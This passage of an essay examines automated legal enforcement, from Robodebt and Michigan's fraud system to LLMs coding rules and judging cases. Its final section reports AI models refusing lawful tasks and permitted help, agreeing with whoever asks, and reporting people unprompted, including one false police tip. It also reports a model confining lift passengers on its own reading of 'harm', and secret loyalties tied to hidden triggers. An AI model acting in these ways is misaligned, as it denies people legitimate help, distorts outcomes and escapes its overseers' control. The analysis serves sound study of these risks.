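Even earlier, in November 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, but officials did raise the need for a change in the law in early 2015. The government nevertheless kept the scheme running until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The Prime Minister of Australia's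 *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud as well as to reclaim money. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged 53,633 unemployment claims as fraudulent. In many of these cases, the system made the finding and set the penalty without staff involvement. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

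The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%). The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases that reached staff may already have differed from the others. Even so, staff had let through thousands of findings that were later overturned. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives a final count for more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 of these cases and refunded $20.8 million.

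The reviews covered only people whom the agency had accused, so none of these figures is an error rate for all claims MiDAS processed. The figures also count wrong findings of fraud, a narrower category than wrong findings of overpayment. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and a mismatch between two wage records is weak evidence of intent.

Some of the causes were the same as in Australia. In 72% of the reversals in cases involving staff (about 4,900), the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Missing data caused further errors. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the system often accused people without all the necessary information because of a fault in importing records.

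### Who made the rule

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argues that automated systems both make general policy and decide individual cases, without the protections that normally apply to each. In American administrative law, an agency that wants to make a general policy usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons. An agency that decides an individual's case has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. Programmers who decide what counts as income, or how many days make two years, are in effect making a general rule, because their choice applies to everyone. But nobody publishes that choice for comment, and elected officials and courts cannot readily review it.

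In Citron's view, the individual hearing does not make up for this, because the notice rarely explains how the system reached its result and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. The Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* for how much procedure a person is due adds to the problem, because it weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to work out why a program demands $200 too much. A court that considers one claimant at a time may never order this work, because the fee far exceeds the $200 at stake, even if the program makes the same mistake for 1,000 people and the expert's work would save them $200,000.

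Citron also claims that programmers "inevitably" alter the rules they encode, which is too strong. Once somebody has settled how to count the days, a programmer who writes "more than ten days" for a ten-day limit has not altered the rule. In Robodebt, officials decided to use averaging, so the programmers were less to blame. The main argument still holds, because the officials also made a general policy through software, without the change in the law that some of their colleagues thought they needed.

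Supporters of rules as code reply that writing a program forces people to notice ambiguities that a caseworker could resolve differently every day without telling anyone. They add that when someone finds an error in a program, they can trace it to a particular line and identify everyone it affected. The speed-limit experiment supports the first point, since it revealed a gap in traffic law that had remained through decades of ordinary policing. Michigan supports the second, since reviewers there could attribute thousands of wrong findings to a single calculation, while a clerk who misreads a statute in the same way for ten years may leave no comparable record.

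However, whether an error can be traced depends on who can see the code. Merigoux and colleagues could correct the family benefit rule because OpenFisca publishes its source. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2023), in *Rules, Computation and Politics*, had no access to the official program for French housing benefit. They had to rebuild the calculation and interview the ministry staff who write the housing rules, which led them to three types of small programming choices that nobody had noticed. Few claimants could do the same. An error in secret code is traceable in principle, but the people who made it are best placed to trace it. Citron's own remedies include making the encoded rules more transparent, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to.

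### Language models as the programmers

Coding law by hand is slow. The Catala project coded about 15% of section 121 in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. Direct File, the US government's free tax-filing software, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*. Language models could make this work much cheaper, and they have improved quickly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a 2025 test on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code written by GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid. This code followed the grammar of the language but could still get the law wrong.

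Han and colleagues asked newer models to turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each box on a form. They ran the programs on sample returns, had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value, and then tested the result on returns that accountants had prepared independently. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6's programs got 95% of the returns entirely right at the first attempt and 100% after repair. When GPT-6 worked out the returns without writing a program, it got at most 66% right, even with web search. Other models did much worse at first. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, started at 52.5% and reached 95% after debugging its own program.

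A perfect score still leaves some of the program unchecked, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches. Han and colleagues also tried to prove that each of 50 boxes from Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched the reference program. They proved that 43 did. The other seven differed, six because of the model's errors and one because of an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

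Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they need much less interpretation than statutes. Tax officials have already interpreted the law when they write an instruction such as "subtract line 12 from line 11". *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) gave models the harder task of translating ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions. Nine models each translated every provision, and a solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two versions gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare gave different answers for at least one combination of facts.

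Some of the disagreements came from plain mistakes. Kimi K2.5, for example, took a rule about who must prove that a contract term was negotiated and treated it as an extra condition for calling the term unfair. Others reflected uncertainty in the law. Eight models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for the police. The answer depends on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data, and the European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about how to read it. An agency that had asked only one of these models would have received a program with no sign that the point was disputed. Comparing several models exposes such disputes, but it doesn't expose mistakes that all the models share.

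Most of these tests compare a program with somebody's reading of the law. Bae also compared programs with 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they were small or medium-sized enterprises. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's own reading of the law 98.9% of the time but with the companies' disclosures only 89% of the time, a gap that a test against Bae's reading alone would not have revealed. Some disclosures may have been wrong, and Bae attributes most of the gap to missing facts, such as who owned each firm.

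A transitional provision in a 2014 amendment, outside the main text of the law, let firms that had outgrown the new size limits keep their old status until March 2018. Adding this provision and a related limit on grace periods to Bae's hand-written program raised its agreement with the 2015–2017 disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%. The status of those firms after March 2018 is still unsettled. The disclosures match one reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings differ, but no court has ruled on the question.

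Bae also examined a German rule under which hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to keep offering them. A hospital below the minimum can still qualify on its forecast for the coming year unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about the forecast. Bae could encode the minimum but not the doubts. Over the years studied, the share of hospitals below the minimum that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%, as the rules for reviewing forecasts changed. A program that checked only the minimum would have excluded all of these hospitals.

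## How language models decide legal cases

A language model can apply the German standard of "justified substantial doubts" in the legislature's own words, without anyone having to encode it. Given a hospital's forecast and the insurers' objections, the model can reach a decision and write out its reasons. How far to trust that decision depends on how clear the law is. In experiments where the law pointed to one answer, recent models followed the law more closely than federal judges did. In cases where lawyers disagree, models have changed their answers when the question was reworded, or for no visible reason.

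### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The facts came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experimenters portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and made the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. This "2 by 2" design gives four versions of the appeal, which lets researchers measure the effect of each change separately.

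GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked. The sample of judges was small, with 31 spread over four versions, or about eight for each.

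Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident in which a court must choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, applying a rule if it sits in Wyoming and a standard if it sits in South Dakota. GPT-5 followed the law in every case. The 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two states at random. The judges did somewhat better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every case, but some other models did not.

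The gap probably overstates how much worse judges are in practice. A federal judge would normally have a law clerk research a technical question like this one and write a memo. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because Klerman and Spamann made their experiment public before OpenAI trained the model. Even so, GPT-5 got every case right under both kinds of norm, which shows that it has mastered this piece of doctrine.

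### Formalism and the better judge

Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o's closer attention to the law made it a better or worse judge, and do not conclude that the models are better. They point out that most people would not consider the law students it resembled qualified to be judges. They also suggest that the human judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Posner returned to this doubt in an April 2026 lecture, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

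The comparison with students does not show that a model's formalism is a defect. Students also have little experience of witnesses, lawyers or the consequences of a judgment, and any of these gaps could explain why nobody appoints them as judges. Sympathy for a war-crimes defendant is also not an obvious example of a judge correcting a bad rule. On this evidence, the judges' pattern was distorted and GPT-4o's was not, because the portrayal of the defendant had no bearing on the legal question and judges who responded to it let an excluded factor influence their decisions.

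The argument for judges departing from a rule is stronger when the rule gives a bad result, as it does for Fuller's passenger who dozes off while waiting for a train. Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this conflict between a rule and justice in a particular case in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. Their six experiments used short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rule against the circumstances. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

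Asking the models for reasons made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people. An office that uses such a model may therefore get opposite decisions on the same file depending on whether its one-line instruction says "apply the law" or "reach a just result." A human official given either instruction would probably still give some weight to the other aim.

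Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training text. Judicial opinions contain what he calls the "official story" of the law, in which a rule and its precedents lead to the result. They seldom mention the sympathy, politics or fatigue that may also have influenced the judge. A model trained on opinions could therefore learn to decide cases the way judges say they do. Posner treats this as a limitation, but people who appear in court are entitled to expect judges to mean what they write, and a model that follows the official story may in that respect be more faithful to the law than the judges who wrote the opinions.

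### What a score of 100% measures

A score for following "the law" measures agreement with an answer that the experimenters chose. That answer is hard to dispute under Wyoming's rule, since everybody knows where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion. Suppose it lets a judge choose either state. A model that always chooses the expected state then scores 100%, and a group of judges who divide evenly scores 50%, though all of their decisions are lawful. The judges score lower because they exercised their discretion in different ways, while the model either gave it up or exercised it the same way every time.

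The experimenters also supplied the facts, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying or notice that a payslip had the wrong date. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the other stages of enforcement, where much of the damage in Robodebt and Michigan began.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied rules that have no set of correct answers to check against. They use the term "interpretive ambiguity" for cases where reasonable readers can apply the same rule to the same facts and reach different conclusions. This ambiguity arises when drafters write vague or conflicting rules, and also when someone applies a carefully drafted rule to facts that nobody foresaw.

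Their opening example puts GPT-4 in charge of a lift, under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. It let them out only after learning that some time had passed, because holding them longer might do more harm than good. Each decision rests on a possible reading of "harm", and the law's text gives no reason to prefer either.

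To limit such disagreement, courts follow precedent and correct one another on appeal, agencies issue regulations that clarify statutes, and judges use canons, which are conventional guides to reading legal texts. He and colleagues argue that AI developers have neglected comparable safeguards. Their main concern is constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles written in ordinary language. If the model takes "harm" to mean physical injury in one critique and includes hurt feelings in the next, the training rewards inconsistent behaviour. These principles are not legal norms, because no public authority made them, but they too can be interpreted in different ways.

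To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues ask a panel of interpreters whether a given response complies with a rule. If p is the share who answer yes, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel divides evenly. On a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The first experiment used a panel of five openly available language models. The rules were 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and the scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations on two of these rules, one of which was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's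 benefit".

He and colleagues then compared the models' ordinary judgments with those they gave when told to read a rule narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two methods gave opposite answers, all five models' ordinary judgments leaned towards the broad reading on average. On a few rules, such as one against toxicity, racism and sexism, most models leaned towards the narrow reading. Models therefore favour a method of interpretation even when they aren't told which to use, and the method varies from rule to rule. These results are compatible with the formalism that Posner and Saran found, since a model can disregard sympathy and still read a rule's words broadly.

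### Instructing the reader or rewriting the rule

One way to reduce disagreement is to tell every interpreter which interpretive strategy to use. He and colleagues wrote 12 strategies, two modelled on the broad and narrow approaches and ten on more specific canons. They gave these one at a time to the five models, which applied the five rules that had caused the most disagreement to 5,000 conversations. Disagreement about each rule was at or near its highest when no strategy was specified. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

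Permitting fewer strategies can raise the entropy, although he and colleagues also argue that having fewer to choose from can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose ten of the 12 strategies lead to "complies" and two lead to "violates", so that D is 0.65. If an authority then permits only four strategies, including both that lead to "violates", the split is two to two and D rises to 1. The claim does hold if only one strategy remains and every model applies it identically, but models often fail to apply a strategy identically.

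The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. In this experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all 12 interpreters by adopting each strategy in turn. A smaller model received a few conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The program kept the version that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process until the improvement became negligible, up to a limit of ten rounds. In a second approach, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters of the original text.

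Both approaches worked well by this measure. The original rule, "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", had an average entropy of 0.413 across 5,000 new conversations, about what one dissenter among the 12 would produce in every conversation. The revised rule, which requires a response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033, equivalent to a lone dissenter in 8% of the conversations and none in the rest. The best revisions of the other four rules lowered their average entropy from 0.265–0.345 to 0.016–0.096.

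However, a rule can become easier to agree on by requiring less. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision only forbids responses that promote or condone them. A response that discusses a massacre without comment arguably breaks the original but complies with the revision. Seven human reviewers compared the old and new texts, and for each revision that He and colleagues selected, most saw no substantial change in meaning. The penalty for long edits offers only limited protection against changes in meaning, because adding "not" reverses a rule with just four more characters.

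He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a result that matches what the rulemaker intended. For "good cause", it might well produce the same fixed hospital-stay test a programmer would write. The method is safer as a drafting aid that shows the responsible authority where readers disagree and lets it choose the new wording.

### Asking the same question again

When a court is divided, a model's answer may depend partly on chance. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and presenting both sides' arguments with equal strength. They then asked three other models who should win each case, giving each model the same prompt 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls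 how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a case if at least one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, only one or two answers differed. Others were split more evenly. If a model finds for one party in 14 of 20 runs, the other party wins 30% of the time by luck, and two runs will disagree 42% of the time. They also ran o1 on 50 of the cases and found it unstable on 14, but its temperature was fixed at a setting that allows more randomness.

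A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. The law may therefore have permitted both outcomes, each with acceptable reasons, and an appeal court that saw only one of them would have had no grounds to object. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Chance is harder to detect in the models' decisions because each one comes with a reasoned opinion. An official who dislikes the first answer can also abuse the inconsistency by asking again and keeping only the second.

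The models agreed with the real courts about half the time (54% for GPT-4o, 53% for Claude 3.5 and 46% for Gemini 1.5). These rates are a poor measure of their legal ability, because the judges had disagreed and the summaries presented both sides as equally strong. The models agreed with one another more often, 70–79% of the time. This may be because the summaries favoured one party in ways the full record did not, or because similar training gave the models similar leanings.

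Changing the wording of a question has a larger effect. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways. Some versions just swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer under all nine wordings. Under the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer to every dispute, so their answers can hardly have depended on what the policies said.

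Requiring the same answer under all nine wordings understates how consistent the models were. The double negatives confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15 models, gave the same answer under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that wording considerably affected the results across several models and methods.

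Replacing the model can change the answer more than rephrasing the question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 answers from five AI systems to the classic contract law question of whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if compensation would leave the other side no worse off. In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Because the systems were advising on what to do, both recommendations could be consistent with the law. But a business that switched from one model to the other would usually get the opposite advice, even if the facts and the law stayed the same.

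Newer models may also agree too much. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three human examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. The examiners and the models agreed where the grading regulations prescribed how to treat a point. On points the regulations didn't cover, such as how much a missing citation should lower the grade, the examiners split two to one, and each side applied its reading consistently. Twenty-two of the 26 models came close to the majority's grades and none consistently adopted the minority's reading, so a candidate who would have persuaded one examiner in three might persuade almost no model.

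Fifteen exam answers are not much evidence, and models do not always converge. Vernie and Grabmair found eight models evenly divided over the EU's AI Act. Still, the Thai result shows a weakness in using stability to measure quality. A developer who chooses the model that agrees best with a human panel will also choose the majority's reading of every unsettled point, and people may mistake the resulting consistency for settled law.

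### Asking a chatbot what a word means

American judges often give a disputed word its "ordinary meaning", the meaning ordinary speakers of English would give it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which an insurance policy covered. The reply was that it could. In a later case Newsom asked several models what "physically restrained" means, because the court had to decide whether the phrase covers someone a robber threatens with a gun but never touches.

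Newsom argues that language models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because developers train them on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and internet comments. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* reports that he conceded that models invent things, that their training leaves out speech that never reached the internet, and that litigants might learn to manipulate them. He doubted that any of these problems ruled out using a model's answer as one piece of evidence among several. This proposal is more modest than having a model decide the case, and the answer about the trampoline did not affect the outcome. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel that included Newsom and agreed that models should not have the final word in a dispute.

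Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had made a similar case for contracts under the name "generative interpretation". In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that the method has two gaps. The reliability gap is that irrelevant details of the procedure can change the result. The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the result measures meaning, even when it is repeatable. They point out that a survey of breakfast cereal buyers could produce a precise estimate of the sun's temperature without being a sensible way to measure it.

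To demonstrate the reliability gap, Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's questions about landscaping to GPT-3.5. This time the model answered that a trampoline is not typically landscaping. It had first defined "landscaping", and small chance differences in the definition affected its answer. When the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers fell by about 30%. A chat window shows a judge only one of these conversations. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use Newsom's two opinions to argue that interface design affects how judges use a model. An interface that displayed twenty answers side by side would at least have revealed the problem.

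Grimmelmann and colleagues also reran one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model that Arbel and Hoffman used had rated "second" more than 100 times as likely as "first". A later model from the same company rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second". The later result also depended on wording, since "first" was twice as likely in "the ___ filing" but "second" was five times as likely in "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91% of the time, whichever date it contained.

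GPT-4 models were less sensitive to the order of the options but reacted to the spouses' names. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second date 18% of the time when Jennie was filing and Mark would have to pay, and 49% of the time when the names were reversed. In most of the remaining runs it hedged. This is more troubling than random variation because the payer's name is legally irrelevant, and a court that relied on such answers could produce a distorted pattern of decisions even if each one was defensible.

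Arbel and Hoffman had also offered numbers as evidence of meaning, and Grimmelmann and colleagues show that these numbers measure different things. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that policyholders were 90% likely to expect cover for a burglary. The "90%" was text the model generated, and its probability of generating that text was only about 54%. In another example, Arbel and Hoffman used models' numerical representations of words to measure how close an insurance clause about floods was to various natural and man-made causes. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied two technical settings in this calculation. Of the four combinations, one supported the appeals court's reading of "flood", one contradicted it, one was inconclusive and one failed the method's own quality check.

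Some of the same objections apply to judges who rely on dictionaries and intuition. They can choose among dictionaries, and hardly anyone checks whether a judge would understand a word the same way next month. Most of the failures that Grimmelmann and colleagues demonstrate come from models that were already old at the time of publication. Better models and repeated questioning could narrow the reliability gap considerably. Newsom ran each question ten times in the second case.

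Running one model ten times is like asking one person ten times, so the spread of its answers does not show how ten different people would answer. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers would be the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning. If 55 of them called a trampoline landscaping and 45 did not, and a model said yes every time, its answers would match the majority but not show the disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about Newsom's question, which assumes that a correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. Critics have focused on the second assumption, but the first may fail in the hardest cases.

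Purushothama and colleagues had something close to Roberts's poll, with about 30 human answers for each of their 138 disputes. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 matched the human majority 83% of the time, after they had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its probabilities. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked, and her home insurance covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of the human respondents did. An error rate of one in six is too high for a tool that judges would consult mainly when the meaning is in doubt. A current model might well do better, and repeating the comparison with one would be far more informative than knowing the size of its training data.

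Hoffman has since tried a different kind of validation. *Contract MadLibs*, on the profhoffman blog, describes an experiment that hid a term in a contract and asked people and models to pick the original from four options. Laypeople chose correctly about half the time, practising lawyers mostly did better, and models were right nearly 90% of the time. This is good evidence that models can predict what the parties to a contract wrote, which is useful to a court trying to fill a gap as the parties would have done. It offers less support for Newsom's use of models, because the models recovered the drafters' words so much more often than laypeople did that they were not reading the contract as an ordinary person would.

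## How a model's trained behaviour changes enforcement

A model can predict the terms of a contract well and still do a poor job in a government agency. It may decline to read a file, agree with whichever official spoke last, or report someone nobody asked it to watch. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, satisfy users and finish tasks. The habits this training produces may work in ordinary conversation but can distort the law when a model helps enforce it.

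In the table below, "measured" means researchers counted or observed the behaviour itself. Every effect it lists on real enforcement is an inference, because most of the tests took place in chat windows and simulated workplaces.

| Trained behaviour | Stage it mainly affects | Likely effect on enforcement | Evidence for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to rules whatever their merit | Appeal | Too much | Measured in 18 model configurations |
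| Refusal of lawful tasks | Detection, fact-finding | Too little | Measured on harmless prompts |
| Agreement with whoever is asking | Interpretation, appeal | Tilted towards the user | Measured in two older models |
| Political slant | Detection, interpretation of standards | Tilted towards one side | Argued |
| Unprompted reporting | Detection | Too much, and uneven | Measured in simulations; one false tip on a real police site |
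| Exploiting the letter of a rule | Interpretation, sanction | Too little or too much, depending on the model's goal | Observed in simulations |
| Secret loyalty | Any | Tilted towards a hidden beneficiary | Argued, with support from experiments on hidden triggers |

### Deference to rules whatever their merit

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models take into account that some rules do not deserve obedience when someone asks for help getting round one. The paper calls a rule "defeated" if the body that made it had no authority to do so, if its content is indefensible, or if it is applied unfairly, for example retroactively. The term also covers valid rules that a particular person has a compelling reason to break.

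For the test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users, such as a journalist trying to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. About 210 of these were controls, in which the rule was just and a good model should refuse. Automated checks removed cases whose injustice was debatable or in which the user proposed something, like forgery, that would by itself justify a refusal. The remaining requests went to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, with no other instructions. GPT-5.4 then classified each response without being shown the name of the model that wrote it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its classifications and almost always agreed on whether the model had helped.

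In 19,430 evaluations of requests about defeated rules, meaning rules that did not deserve obedience, the models gave usable advice 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the controls. The models therefore distinguished bad rules from good ones to some extent, but they still withheld help in about three quarters of the defeated-rule cases.

The risk of harm explains only some of the refusals. An automated check found that 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases called for knowledge that could do harm in other settings, often because they involved computer or physical security. The models still refused in 59.6% of the remaining cases, which the check classed as safe.

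The models differed widely. The five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7–10.8% of the defeated-rule requests, and letting the main version reason before answering made almost no difference. Grok-4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of the controls, and Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive rather than more discerning. That is a little harsh, because the gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average gap of 20.3. In relative terms, though, Grok-4 was less than twice as likely to help with defeated-rule requests as with controls, whereas the models as a whole were nearly six times as likely.

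GPT-5.4 classified the models' responses in 57.5% of the defeated-rule cases as considering whether the rule deserved obedience. More than half of the refusals contained such reasoning, so models often refused even when their responses identified the problem with a rule. The true share is probably lower, because the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 overcounted this reasoning.

Only some of these refusals would distort the law. Governments made the rule in 256 of the 1,290 cases, while the others involve employers, landlords, schools and similar bodies. An unjust statute may also be valid, and refusing to help someone break a valid statute does not distort the law. A model distorts the law more clearly when it treats a rule as binding even though the body that made it exceeded its powers. The models withheld help least often in the group that contains these cases, but still did so 67.1%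 of the time.

A response that counts as a refusal can also be good legal advice. Every user asked for help breaking a rule, and a response that offered only alternatives counted as a refusal. If a tenant asked how to hide her child from a landlord who unlawfully bans families, a model that only explained how to challenge the ban would be scored as refusing, the same as a model that ended the conversation.

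Robodebt shows how deference could lead to too much enforcement. Suppose a benefit recipient had asked a chatbot how to avoid paying a demand based on averaged income. A model that treated the demand as settled might have suggested paying in instalments, and the recipient would have paid a debt that did not exist. The harm arises at the appeal stage, because the recipient never contests the demand. *Blind Refusal* measured what models wrote, not what users did next, so this effect is an inference.

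Pattison and colleagues also expect a slower effect. People have long used public forums to share ways around unjust or absurd rules. If they start asking chatbots instead, and the chatbots refuse to answer, the forums will stop accumulating this advice, and it may become harder to find even for people who never use a chatbot.

### Refusal of lawful tasks

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. A standard example is a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui and colleagues, cited by Pattison and colleagues, compared 32 models' safety scores with how often they refused harmless prompts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that an agency that chooses the model with the highest safety score is likely to get one that refuses more lawful requests.

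The shopkeeper is trying to detect a breach of the law, and officials need to ask similar questions. A fraud investigator may want to know how people forge payslips, and a prosecutor may need a summary of several hundred threatening messages. If a model refuses, the work goes back to staff who may not have time for it. Enforcement would then be weakest for offences whose evidence looks most like a harmful request. This would harm victims of threats more than an office that had received a form late.

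Suppose a model refuses 1% of 1,000 complaints about wages and 20% of 1,000 complaints about threats. That leaves 10 wage complaints and 200 threat complaints for staff to read. If they have time for only 60, chosen at random, about 143 threat complaints will go unread, although no official decided to give them less attention.

Some refusals protect people from an abuse of power. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model, which reports high refusal rates on a group of tasks that includes surveillance. A request to monitor a suspect under a court order can look much like a request to monitor a critic of the government. A model that refuses both requests prevents unlawful monitoring but also obstructs lawful monitoring. An enforcement agency would have to give the model a reliable way to tell the requests apart, such as access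 to the court order.

### Agreement with whoever is asking

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. Training can encourage it because developers reward answers that people prefer, and people often prefer answers that confirm what they already think.

The constant reversals in Coan and Surden's simulation may be an example of trained behaviour affecting a legal outcome. A single reversal might be a reasonable response to a good argument, but if a model reverses every time, the outcome depends on who speaks last. The simulation tested two older models on constitutional questions, so it offers limited guidance on how a current model would treat a benefit claim.

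If the tendency carries over, its effect depends on who is using the model. If a caseworker enters the file of the claimant who spent a week in hospital and adds that her excuse looks weak, an agreeable model would find reasons to demand the $200. If the claimant could talk to the same model herself, objecting twice might persuade it to excuse her. Enforcement favours the user in both cases, and a claimant who accepts the first answer does worse than one who argues, even if their files are identical.

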